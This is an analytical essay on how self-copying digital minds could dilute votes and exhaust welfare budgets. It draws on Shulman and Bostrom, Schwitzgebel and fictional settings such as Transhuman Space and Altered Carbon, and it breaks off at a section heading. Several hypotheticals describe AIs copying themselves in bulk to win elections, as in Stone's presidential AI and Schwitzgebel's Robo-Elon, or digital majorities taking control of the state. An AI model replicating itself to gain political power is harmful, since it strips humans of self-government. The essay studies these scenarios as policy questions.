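# Copying, forking and vote dilution in fictional societies with AI citizens

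## What citizenship assumes about people, and how copying breaks it

Many works of science fiction, including novels, television series, role-playing games and shared worlds built by many contributors, give artificial minds some or all of the legal rights of human citizens. These minds are software, so anyone with enough computers can copy them. One citizen could therefore become a thousand overnight, each with a plausible claim to a vote and to help from the state. No human country has ever had to plan for that. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) treats this as a problem for real institutions, and argues that political equality, equal payments and free reproduction would conflict once minds could multiply so fast. Fiction writers reached the subject earlier, and their invented laws are the closest thing to worked examples.

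### Minds, instances, forks and lineages

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It is an AI if engineers built it from scratch, or an upload if they copied it from a human brain. Each running copy of a digital mind is called an instance.

In an invented case, a digital mind named Bexley keeps the accounts of a ferry company in a harbour town of 10,000 voters. At noon on Monday she copies herself. Both instances remember the same Monday morning, including an argument with the harbour master about mooring fees. One stays with the ferry company. On Wednesday she finds that it has been underpaying its deckhands, and by Friday she is helping them write a complaint. The other takes a job at the town hospital, spends three nights on a backlog of bills, and by Friday has made a friend there and stopped thinking about boats. If asked that day what the town should spend its money on, the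 two would probably disagree.

The Bexley at the hospital is a fork, a second instance made from a running or stored mind. She shares the first Bexley's past up to noon on Monday and diverges from then on. A lineage is all the instances descended from one original mind, including forks of forks.

It isn't obvious which of the two Bexleys is the "real" one. In *Contract and identity law updated for forks*, a forum discussion of Eclipse Phase, a role-playing game whose characters can back up and copy their minds, a player called DataPacRat proposed that neither copy should count as the original. People would instead number copies the way programmers number versions, so that a copy of DPR.1 becomes DPR.1.1. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. It is easy to see the two Bexleys as instances of one person at five past noon on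 Monday, but harder by Friday, and it would be very hard after ten years. Forks don't always drift apart for good, though. According to *Copy*, an entry in Orion's Arm, a shared world written as an online encyclopedia of the far future, some forks merge back into their originals and others link up as a group mind, while a large population of copies may split into factions and fight.

Lawyers have begun to face a mild form of the same problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the law should treat them as one agent or many. They note that whoever copies an AI has to decide how much to copy: the trained network alone, the network with its standing instructions, or the whole conversation up to that moment. Only the last comes close to what happened to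 Bexley, because it alone gives the copy a particular past.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, put the possible total of digital minds at hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. His loose definition requires several traits from a list that includes steady goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. He counts by role, so one model playing a hundred virtual friends adds a hundred to the total. Meeting this definition does not make today's systems citizens. The philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think future AI systems could qualify as persons but present ones do not. They add that "one person, one vote" assumes persons whom officials can count.

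### What citizenship joins together

Citizenship usually comes with a vote, a claim on public support, and the freedom to have children. All three appear in the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). Article 21 calls for "universal and equal suffrage", articles 22 and 25 cover social security and an adequate standard of living, and article 16 covers the right to found a family. *Fifty years ago, it became official* (2018), an article from the UN population agency UNFPA, reports that a 1968 human rights conference in Tehran went further and gave parents the right to "determine freely and responsibly the number and spacing of their children".

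The Declaration does not limit how many people may hold these rights at once, and there was little reason to include a limit, because human populations grow slowly. Pregnancy lasts about nine months, and in most countries the child cannot vote until eighteen. Parents bear much of the expense and work of raising the child. A population that grows by 1 percent a year takes about seventy years to double, which is long enough to build schools and redraw electoral districts.

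If Bexley and her forks have the same three rights, and every instance copies itself once a day, the lineage grows from one instance to 1,024 after ten days and 16,384 after fourteen. It then holds 62 percent of the vote in a town with 9,999 other voters. In general, a lineage of *k* instances voting alongside *N* other citizens holds *k*/(*N* + *k*) of the votes, and each other citizen holds 1/(*N* + *k*). Each of Bexley's neighbours started with one vote in 10,000 and now has one in 26,383, and this fall in each existing citizen's share of power is called vote dilution.

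Copying also strains the treasury. Suppose the town divides 10 million a month equally among its voters. Each received 1,000 before the copying began and receives 379 after it. Keeping the payment at 1,000 would cost more than 26 million a month, and more than 42 million after one more day of copying. "Population flooding" is a convenient name for growth too fast for institutions built around human birth rates.

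The town could save itself by limiting just one of the three rights, the right to copy, and votes and payments could both stay equal. If it takes away only the forks' votes, the treasury still empties. If it takes away only their support, the forks still have a majority and can vote the support back at the next election. The town could also keep votes and payments equal by treating the whole lineage as one citizen, but then the Bexley at the hospital must share a ballot with the Bexley at the ferry office, and the two no longer agree.

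Slowness and cost protect the town in different ways. If copying is instant but expensive, Bexley cannot afford 16,384 forks on an accountant's pay, but a rich citizen can buy a majority in an afternoon. Nobody can surprise the town when copying is free but slow, but the population keeps growing, and those who make new citizens pass the whole expense to everyone else. Human reproduction has been both slow and costly, so human states could grant all three rights without asking which of the two protected them. Given long enough, a human population could in principle outgrow any welfare system too. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) observes that with digital minds, a safety net needs limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

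### Copying a mind and building a new one

A society can also add artificial citizens by building new minds, each with its own design and history. This is closer to human birth than copying is, but in large numbers it increases the population just as much. If a factory had built 16,383 newly designed minds in that fortnight, the town's grant would have fallen to the same 379 and each old resident's vote would have shrunk by the same amount.

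New minds with varied designs and histories may spread their votes across every party on the ballot. Forks start as adults with the same opinions, so a citizen who makes a thousand of them the night before an election can predict nearly all their votes from her own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes briefly that under "one mind, one vote", where every instance the law recognizes as a person gets one equal vote, most power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. This advantage fades as forks diverge. After ten years of separate jobs, friends and grudges, they may disagree too much to vote as a bloc.

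Fiction often blurs the line between copying minds and building new ones. A production line that installs one trained mind in a thousand robot bodies is copying, even if everyone in the story calls it manufacturing, and the thousand robots are one lineage. But a maker who can choose the opinions of newly built minds can create a voting bloc without copying anyone.

### Three questions to ask of a story

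Three questions bring out how a story with artificial citizens handles all this:

1. Can anyone copy or mass-produce its artificial minds?
2. Do the new minds get votes or public support?
3. Does the story state a rule about them, and show where the rule leads?

Whether a mind can be copied in a given setting seldom has a plain yes-or-no answer. Orion's Arm grades copies by fidelity. An alpha is the original or an exact duplicate, a beta comes from a detailed scan of the mind's physical state, and a gamma is reconstructed from outside observation and records. Some of the setting's robots can duplicate themselves exactly at will, while others, the Polarisers, run on quantum-encrypted processing that blocks exact copying. Low fidelity alone does not rule out vote dilution, because a rough copy might still swing an election if the law counts it as a citizen. A single successful copy nearly settles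 the question, since the society then has the technology even if the plot never returns to it.

A story *faces the problem* when its minds can multiply, the new minds hold or demand votes or support, and the plot follows the consequences. A novel about Bexley might follow the council election at the end of the fortnight, with the ferry lineage split over the deckhands' pay and the other residents in court trying to stop the count.

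A story *supplies a stated barrier* when something in its world limits the number of minds and the story, or its author, connects that limit with the danger. The barrier is usually a reproduction rule, meaning any law, custom, price or physical fact that limits how many new minds can come into being or who may make them. One example is the ban on "xoxing", slang for copying a digital mind, in the role-playing game Transhuman Space. In *Notes on "Xoxing" in Transhuman Space*, Phil Masters (2011) attributes the ban to public fear of digital minds replicating, swamping the Web and "all demanding voting rights". He admits that players, himself included, had come to read the ban more broadly than the main rulebook strictly supports.

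The remaining verdict is the *silent sidestep*, in which some feature of the world again keeps copies out of the electorate, but nothing in the story connects that feature with the problem. For example, Bexley's mind might sit in a crystal that no machine can read, and the other characters might mention the crystal only when it needs repair. Elections in her town run smoothly, but readers never learn that the crystal is the reason.

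In some stories, the law treats every copy as property. This keeps copies from voting or drawing on public funds, so in effect the law is a barrier. It counts as a stated barrier only if someone gives the number of copies as a reason for it. If the owners act from greed or contempt and nobody has thought about elections, the story avoids the problem, even if it deals with slavery at length.

### Why shared worlds write their laws down

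Novelists can leave out electoral law if no scene depends on it, and most readers will not miss it. Readers have to infer the rule, if there is one, from who votes. Games allow less vagueness, because a player whose character owns a copying machine will try to use it, probably on the first evening, and whoever is running the game must then immediately decide who owns the character's house.

Shared worlds have a related need, since dozens of contributors must write about one society without contradicting each other. Orion's Arm is an extreme case, which *The Best of Orion's Arm*, an essay by a longtime reader, calls "a wiki without a franchise". Its encyclopedia is the main work, unlike those that fans compile from a film series. It can include an entry with no characters or plot, such as *Copy Rights* (Sandberg, 2001), which lists ways a legal system might treat a copy, from full equality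 with the original to a bare right not to be deleted.

When a reader asked what threats certain restrictions in the Eldraeverse guarded against, its author, Alistair Young (2016), replied with a definition of "autohegemonization", his word for copying oneself repeatedly in an attempt to outcompete everyone else. The setting also has a written constitution, *The Imperial Charter*, under which each new citizen buys a share in the state at the market price.

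An explicit law is easier to test than an implied one, but it is no more likely to be wise, and its author may not like it. *Forum Culture*, the Orion's Arm community guide, warns newcomers not to infer members' opinions from the setting.

Fiction can expose a policy's logic. If a law gives every fork a vote on the day it is created, a story can show a character using the loophole, and readers can check each step. But a story cannot show how many people would use it, because the author decides whether Bexley stops at one fork or goes on to 16,384. Plots need trouble, so laws probably fail more often in fiction than they would in reality. Peaceful settings mislead in the opposite direction. A utopia in which nobody abuses copying is poor evidence that nobody would, because the author chose that outcome.

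## The two problems Shulman and Bostrom describe

Bexley filled her town with copies for the sake of the example. Shulman and Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, give reasons to expect something similar from real digital minds, whether or not any of them wants power. They describe two problems that could arise even if everyone involved meant well. First, digital minds could become so numerous that their combined claims overwhelm those of humans. Second, a single digital mind could gain so much more than a human from the same money or electricity that an equal split would be hard to defend.

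In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such minds, which he called "utility monsters" because they gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. He used them to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, since it seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think the word "monster" insults beings that may have wonderful lives, so they use "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They also define a "super-patient" as a being with higher moral status than a human, whose interests would count for more even if they were no stronger. Some philosophers deny that any being could have higher moral status than a human, so the paper is mostly about super-beneficiaries.

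All of this assumes that digital minds matter morally, which may be hard to establish. In *The Full Rights Dilemma* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects that there will be AI systems whose personhood is debatable. If we treat them as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for no one's benefit, and if we don't, we may seriously wrong them. Readers of fiction often don't face this doubt because the robot is a likeable character.

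### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

The argument starts from how easily digital minds can be copied. Companies will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to cover its cost. The number of minds could then grow exponentially, or faster, until something else limits it, and population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in less than a lifetime.

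Copying could also drive down wages. Suppose clients pay an accountant 3,000 a month, and running one more instance of Bexley costs 5. Whoever starts that instance makes a profit of 2,995, so competitors start their own and undercut one another until the fee is close to 5. A human accountant who needs 600 a month cannot live on that, and neither can an older digital mind that costs 8 a month to run. Shulman and Bostrom think wages could fall towards this level, machine subsistence, if copying continues until natural resources run short. Humans without savings or property would then need public support to stay alive, just as the number of other claimants was rising fastest. The claims would have no natural limit, because any money left after running costs could pay for another mind.

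Cheap copying may also shorten digital minds' lives. An owner can delete an outdated mind and immediately start the newest edition on the same hardware, whereas a human replacement starts out as a baby. Many digital minds could therefore die young even though they could have lived for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this loss could give them an especially strong claim to assistance. A society could therefore have to spend an enormous amount to keep each mind running, even if its digital population held steady.

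In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked how soon after the first digital mind the total welfare capacity of digital minds, meaning their capacity to benefit or suffer harm, would match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Even the slowest growth between these estimates, from a billion to a trillion, is a doubling about every six months.

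Those figures call for caution. The respondents had to assume the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, which makes fast growth more likely. The sample also probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously. A few respondents expected very slow growth, which raised the mean for the billion mark to 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

### A fixed budget and a growing electorate

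Simple utilitarianism implies that we should give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it stopped being useful. Few people would accept that, and Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend it. Their more troubling point is that equal payments, equal votes and reproductive freedom cause serious difficulty even without assuming utilitarianism. Their example is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which many people have proposed to address unemployment caused by AI.

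An invented country has 100 million human adults and pays each of them 1,000 a month from a fixed monthly budget of 100 billion. A thousand digital minds become full citizens, and every mind, copies included, then makes one copy a year. At that rate, one mind becomes 1,024 in ten years, and the original thousand become more than 250 million in eighteen. The payment per citizen and the human share of the vote fall by the same proportion, as they did in Bexley's town.

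| Years | Digital minds | Monthly payment | Human share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1.02 million | 990 | 99% |
| 15 | 32.8 million | 753 | 75% |
| 16 | 65.5 million | 604 | 60% |
| 17 | 131 million | 433 | 43% |
| 18 | 262 million | 276 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.05 billion | 87 | 9% |
| 25 | 33.6 billion | 3 | 0.3% |

Over the first ten years, the payment falls by only 1 percent, and a government with other worries might reasonably ignore it. Seven years later, humans have lost their majority, and the payment is no longer enough to live on if a human needs 600 a month.

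Digital citizens could survive longer. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life, so a digital mind would need only 5 a month where a human needs 600. The equal payment would stay above 5 until the twenty-fifth year, eight years after it had become too small to keep humans alive. Humans would do even worse if the government spent its money wherever it bought the most life, because the same amount would always sustain a digital mind for longer.

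In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, David Mathers replies that a state can pay people unequally without discriminating unfairly. Many countries give disabled citizens benefits that others do not receive, and few people think this unjust. Humans could likewise receive more than digital minds because they need more.

He is right about the fairness, and paying by need would give the humans about six more years. If the invented country paid 600 to each human and 5 to each digital mind, its budget would cover 8 billion digital minds. The digital population passes that number in the twenty-third year.

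Mathers also objects that the paper offers little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. The responses that Caviola and Saad collected include a much more modest working assumption, that digital minds will start out about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and then improve. If so, digital citizens would run out of money at the same time as human ones. Humans would be no better off, because an equal payment shrinks as the number of claimants grows, whatever each claimant costs to keep alive.

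The fixed budget is a pessimistic assumption, because digital minds would work and produce wealth. But a mind on subsistence wages earns only enough to keep running, which leaves nothing to tax. The government would have to tax the owners of hardware, land and energy, some of whom might be very rich. The basic income's survival then depends on whether taxable wealth grows faster than the number of claimants, which copying can increase very quickly.

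The owners might not keep their wealth either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would entitle a large digital majority to political control, including control of public payments and the property system. Humans would then have too few votes to protect the basic income or their own savings.

### Why waiting periods and yearly limits only delay the result

Giving AI copies equal votes would cause problems even in a country that paid its citizens nothing. In his blog post *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, the science fiction writer Eric James Stone imagines an American AI with all the rights of a natural-born citizen. At seventeen, it decides it wants to be president and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is thirty-five, the minimum age for the office, and the copies are eighteen and can register to vote. They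 elect the original even if every human votes against it.

Nobody in this story breaks a law. Stone believes American courts would reject a limit on AI reproduction, as they would reject a limit on how many children people of one race could have. He admits that other AIs might copy themselves in huge numbers to vote against the candidate, though humans would then be an even smaller minority. Eighteen years is also a long time to keep 250 million voters loyal. Stone assumes the copies will still have similar personalities. If they don't, the candidate could lose badly, but human votes would count for just as little.

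In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) pairs Nozick's utility monsters with what he calls fission-fusion monsters, minds that can divide and merge at will. Utility monsters create problems for moral theories that add up benefits, and fission-fusion monsters for theories based on individual rights, which depend on stable, countable individuals.

In an excerpt published as *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel describes a wealthy AI called Robo-Elon, who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. Robo-Elon could also do this the day before a census, or his duplicates could all apply for unemployment benefits and places at community college. Each duplicate would seem to deserve what it asked for. Schwitzgebel also thinks that a new duplicate should probably receive half of the original's money. On that principle, making a million duplicates would leave Robo-Elon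 with about a millionth of his fortune, which might deter him from duplicating himself more than any election law would.

One defence is to make new minds wait before they vote. Schwitzgebel thinks eighteen years would be excessive for minds that are adults from their first day. He suggests seven, which he gives as a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, and concludes that there could still be political chaos after a few election cycles. A seven-year wait only delays the growth shown in the table. The digital electorate in any year consists of the digital minds that existed seven years earlier, so humans lose their majority in year 24 instead of year 17, and the digital electorate keeps doubling. Meanwhile, a growing population of adults lives under laws it had no say in. The wait protects the treasury only if the government also withholds payments.

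Another defence is to let each mind divide only once a year. This would stop Robo-Elon from making a million copies in one night, but as Schwitzgebel notes, the population could still double every year. Every row of the table is already within that limit.

Human reproduction is slowed not only by pregnancy and expense but also by the fifteen to twenty years, at least, before a baby can have children. Schwitzgebel considers imposing similar burdens and delays on AI systems, although the AIs might find this needlessly restrictive. The delay alone would slow growth considerably. If each of the thousand founders could make one copy a year, but every copy had to wait eighteen years before making any, there would be 19,000 digital minds after eighteen years, compared with 262 million without the wait. Growth would eventually settle at about 13 percent a year, which is still much too fast for a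 human welfare system, because the AIs would never stop making copies. The other burdens would have to slow it further.

Merging creates a different loophole. In an earlier blog post, *How Robots and Monsters Might Break Human Moral Systems* (2015), Schwitzgebel imagined a being that divides into a million individuals, each claiming one vote and one cookie from the dole, and then merges back into a single well-fed individual. Such a being could cast a million votes on election day without needing housing for a million people the following week. A waiting period works better here, because the million would have to live apart for years before they could vote, and by then some of them might not want to merge.

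### Nine paths to a super-beneficiary

Robo-Elon's duplicates could take over a government even if they enjoyed life no more than humans do, because elections give each citizen one vote. Super-beneficiaries raise the question of who should get a scarce resource when some citizens gain far more from it than others. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could gain more from resources than humans do.

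| Path | How digital minds could gain more | Many minds or one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copying rapidly adds more minds that can benefit | Many |
| Cost of living | Each mind needs less energy and fewer physical goods | One, though the savings can support more minds |
| Subjective speed | A fast mind lives through many years in one calendar year | One |
| Hedonic skew | A mind spends more of its life in pleasure and less in pain | One |
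| Hedonic range | A mind feels pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce | One |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind wants things that are very easy to provide | One |
| Preference strength | A mind wants things more strongly than any human can | One |
| Objective list goods and flourishing | A mind achieves more knowledge, friendship or virtue | One |
| Mind scale | Much smaller or larger minds turn resources into well-being more efficiently | Either |

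Shulman and Bostrom do not need all nine paths to work. Some depend on a particular theory of what makes a life go well, but most popular theories allow at least one.

Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains, perhaps millions. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed alone doesn't make a year of experience cheaper, but it does let one mind keep spending money on more experience. A digital billionaire could buy a thousand years of experience within a calendar year, while a human billionaire soon runs out of ways to buy more life.

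The argument that minds could feel superhuman pleasure rests on evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or sexual encounter can add nearly as many. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger, second for second, than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as good as the worst torments are bad, and could remove the boredom that makes the tenth slice of cake less enjoyable than the first. Mathers wonders whether a mind that never tired of a pleasure could do anything else. It might repeat one experience indefinitely, which would be a poor life on any theory that values a balance of goods.

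A designer could make a mind whose strongest preference is very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody presses a certain red button at least once. Many philosophers would not count satisfying such preferences as part of a good life. Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because standard utility theory measures how strongly someone wants a thing only against that person's other wants and provides no common scale for comparing different minds. Mathers finds little evidence in the paper that digital minds would in fact have stronger preferences than ours.

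If well-being grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, a fixed budget produces the most well-being when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster than cost, a few enormous minds produce more. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were the human one.

Under some theories of justice, even a real super-beneficiary would not have a stronger claim. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. On this view, the state shares out rights, income and opportunities regardless of how intensely anyone enjoys them, so a mind capable of superhuman bliss would be entitled to no more than its neighbours. But they also argue that an AI with no feelings could be a person in this sense, with a right to vote. A Rawlsian state could therefore give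 a utility monster nothing extra and still have its elections decided by a million copies that feel nothing. The two philosophers reject giving artificial persons the same package of rights as humans, partly because artificial persons would differ so much from humans in identity and survival.

### Many small claims are not one large claim

Reproductive capacity does not fit well among the nine paths. A super-beneficiary is by definition a single being, and copying a mind a thousand times does not make any of the copies better at turning resources into well-being. Mathers accuses the paper of confusing one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. He adds that a large group is not more efficient than a small one just because it is large. He allows that the passage may simply be under the wrong heading.

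A simple case supports him. Suppose each digital mind needs as much as a human and enjoys life exactly as much. A given sum then produces the same well-being whether it supports digital minds or humans, no matter how many digital minds are made. If each digital mind needs only 1/120 as much, the same sum supports 120 times as many lives, so the group is more efficient, but only because each member needs less.

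Shulman and Bostrom separate the two ideas in their abstract, where they contrast the collective benefits of mass-produced minds with individual minds of superhuman capacity. Copying also has a role that is missing from the objection. If only ten cheap digital minds exist, a great fortune will soon give them all they can use. Copying allows the rest of the fortune to pay for new lives. Whether that does good depends on whether it is good to create happy people. Some philosophers think morality gives us reason to improve people's lives but no reason to create new people who would be happy. These philosophers need not want the copies made, although copies that already exist would still have claims like anyone else's.

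A crowd can look like a single utility monster. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, imagine six people dividing a cherry pie. One of them announces that doctors will split her into a hundred people next week and asks for the whole pie now. According to one theory of personal identity, a hundred people already share her body, so her enjoyment counts a hundred times. The other five would lose 32 units of enjoyment each, or 160 altogether. Her gain of 31 units, counted a hundred times, is 3,100, so she gets the pie.

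Briggs and Nolan regard this as absurd, and use it to show that the theory of identity fits badly with certain ways of adding up well-being. The woman enjoys the pie no more than she would have without the appointment, which changes only how many people are at the table according to the theory. Lawmakers could avoid most of the trouble by counting forks only after they have split.

The objection does not solve the problem with one mind, one vote, because a thousand copies cast a thousand votes however efficient they are. Numbers may also matter sooner than exceptional welfare capacity. Caviola and Saad asked separately about digital minds with more than a thousand times the welfare capacity of a human, and most respondents doubted that these would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. A story can raise either problem alone. For example, a thousand android clerks on modest pay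 could take over a city council. In another story, a single machine might demand half the energy of a star but cast only one vote.

### Limits that humans might accept for themselves

Any special rule for digital minds could be called prejudiced, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would resemble racial supremacy. Governments already help their own citizens before poorer foreigners, and people commonly think they owe more to their own community than to strangers. But an AI that has worked for years as a family's assistant may be closer to that family than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

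Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any arrangement against two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever material they run on. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so a fork does not rank below its original just because it began as a copy. Mathers observes that the substrate principle protects less than its name suggests, because someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept it and still give digital minds no rights.

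Limits on copying might still be fair. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would soon restrict births, perhaps by requiring a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents would bankrupt the welfare system. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop people from winning elections by buying the most clones, perhaps by making a citizen share one vote with her copies. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

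This is a good test because it depends on what a being can do, regardless of what it is made of. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that reproduces no faster than a human should face no special limit. The weakness is that the humans in the example restrict themselves, whereas real human legislators would restrict someone else. Since they would give up nothing by passing the law, they could easily believe that they would accept it if they were the ones being restricted.

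In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman go further into what the law might do, though very tentatively. They note that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. If somebody mass-produces minds illegally, the law might give those copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin, so that nobody gains by making them. This would be hard on the copies, who committed no crime, but if they kept full votes, the person who made them could win an election by breaking the law.

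Shulman and Bostrom compare reproductive freedom with freedom of speech, which campaign finance laws may restrict for billionaires. They also suggest that related instances might share some rights and responsibilities, such as ownership of an invention or a common reputation. In their view, once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

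Regulation would need enforcement, and a basement full of computers could hide as many voters as a city has. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, even if it is privately owned. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that examines everything, reports whether it found a crime and then erases its memory of the visit. They don't think consent would solve the problem either, because an unusually obedient mind might agree to terrible working conditions and then copy itself into an enormous underclass whose members had all agreed too.

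### Sharing the wealth

Fair limits on copying would not settle what share of resources humans should get. Shulman and Bostrom compare three divisions: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being would rate the third about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might rate it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. Before anyone knows which side will be stronger, both have reason to prefer this compromise to a gamble on getting everything or nothing.

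If total wealth grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 percent of it would equal everything humanity has today, and Shulman and Bostrom expect growth by many orders of magnitude. Mathers objects that they never explain the figure of 90 percent. He guesses that they assume extra wealth does little for people who are already very well off. But he points out that an earlier paper by Bostrom raised the possibility that future humans might discover expensive new ways to make their lives much better. In that case, accepting only 0.01 percent could be a painful sacrifice.

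Bostrom and Shulman later suggested some minimum shares in a document that also repeats the compromise, noting that the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should own at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them. For 8 billion people this adds up to 0.0008 percent, about a twelfth of the human share in the compromise. The last is that the existing human population should control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, for example 10 percent, which is a thousand times the human share in the compromise.

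Any such bargain would have to survive after digital minds became the majority and could vote to cancel it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement, possibly because their makers designed them to want it. They consider it normal for a majority to support a small group at considerable expense, and give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as examples.

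## Bans, licences and prices on making new minds

The simplest way to keep thousands of copies of Bexley off the electoral roll is to forbid her to copy herself. A milder government could make her apply for a licence, or charge so much for each new citizen that she could afford only one or two. Writers have invented all three kinds of law. With these laws, a government doesn't have to take votes or payments away from people who already have them. But somebody will eventually break them, and the government must then decide what to do with a person who was created illegally.

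### One mind in two bodies

In Richard K. Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002), a device called a stack holds each person's mind, which can move to a new body, or "sleeve", when the old one wears out. United Nations law bans running one personality in two bodies at once, known as dual-sleeving, and the penalty is deletion of the offender's stack.

The law applies only to running minds. The very rich keep copies of themselves in remote storage and update them regularly, so they can come back even if someone destroys their stack. A stored copy cannot vote or claim a pension, so there is little reason to forbid backups. But a rich person with a backup needs only another body to run a second instance, and in the novel only the rich can keep buying new bodies.

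The ban fails to stop a hired gunman named Dimi, who splits his mind to occupy two bodies. If the police caught both copies, each would remember deciding to break the law, because the decision came before the split. Deleting both would kill two people for one decision, while deleting one would leave a single Dimi, just as before the crime. Deletion is an even weaker threat against someone with a hidden backup, who would lose only the memories formed since the last update.

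Bostrom and Shulman expect this kind of problem more generally, because criminal law relies on the fear of personal punishment, and members of a group of minds may be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Penalties might then have to target the group's goals or whoever created the group. For example, if someone rigged an election with forks, a court could throw out the forks' votes, which would damage the plan far more than deleting a few of the voters.

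### Extra copies in Transhuman Space

The ban on xoxing in *Transhuman Space*, a 2002 game designed by David Pulver, has a more openly political purpose. The game's twenty-second century includes self-aware AIs and animals with enhanced intelligence, according to its entry in the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. It also has "ghosts", uploads made by a process that destroys the original brain.

In Steven Ehrbar's *Nonhuman Rights in the Transhuman United States* (2002), the US Supreme Court rules in 2068 that an AI is not a person under the Constitution, however intelligent, though the judges also consider it immoral to treat AIs as mere property. Congress later makes an exception for ghosts and recognizes each as the legal continuation of the human it came from. The same act allows only one active copy at a time, and anyone who activates another faces two to ten years in prison. The extra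 copy, or xox, is a nonperson whose existence is illegal, and the Supreme Court holds that the Constitution does not protect it from destruction.

If Bexley were a ghost in this America, she would be a citizen with savings and a vote. A fork she started would have the same memories and personality but no right to stay alive. If Bexley had switched herself off first, the same fork would presumably have become her legal continuation, so whether the fork is a person depends on whether another Bexley is running.

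This breaks the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination that Shulman and Bostrom use, since the two instances differ only in how they came into existence. The Court argues that xoxes are too similar to ordinary AIs to deserve protection, but legal ghosts are at least as similar. The law does keep copies out of elections, but denying votes to illegal copies would also do that without killing anyone.

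The ban matters most where copies could vote. In *Notes on "Xoxing" in Transhuman Space*, Masters reasons that the issue is clearest with ghosts, because they are citizens in most places, and that the same principle covers any other AI with citizenship. Simple AIs with little will of their own won't ask for a vote, so copying them is mainly a copyright problem. People in the setting are still frightened if a simple AI copies itself, because a well-behaved program should not want to. They suspect it has developed a will of its own and is about to revolt.

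In Ehrbar's account, American courts recognize bioroids, people assembled from vat-grown cells, as full persons. State laws treat them as children from the day of assembly until the age of majority, usually eighteen. When Vermont tried to shorten the wait, a state court struck down the law because it discriminated against people born naturally. Ehrbar mentions no limit on how many bioroids a company may assemble, so a company willing to wait could raise an enormous bloc of voters without copying any minds. The AI in Stone's blog post similarly waits eighteen years to become president.

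National bans also stop applying at the border. Tropedia's *Transhuman Space* page, a fan-written guide, reports that the setting's European Union gives full citizenship to sapient AIs, which American law treats as nonpersons. According to Ehrbar, some Americans accuse an activist group of kidnapping enhanced animals and shipping them to Europe. Software would be far easier to smuggle than animals. If a European country also accepted extra copies, European voters' share of power would shrink, so countries that accepted them would have the most to lose from their neighbours' bans.

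### The Empire's licence

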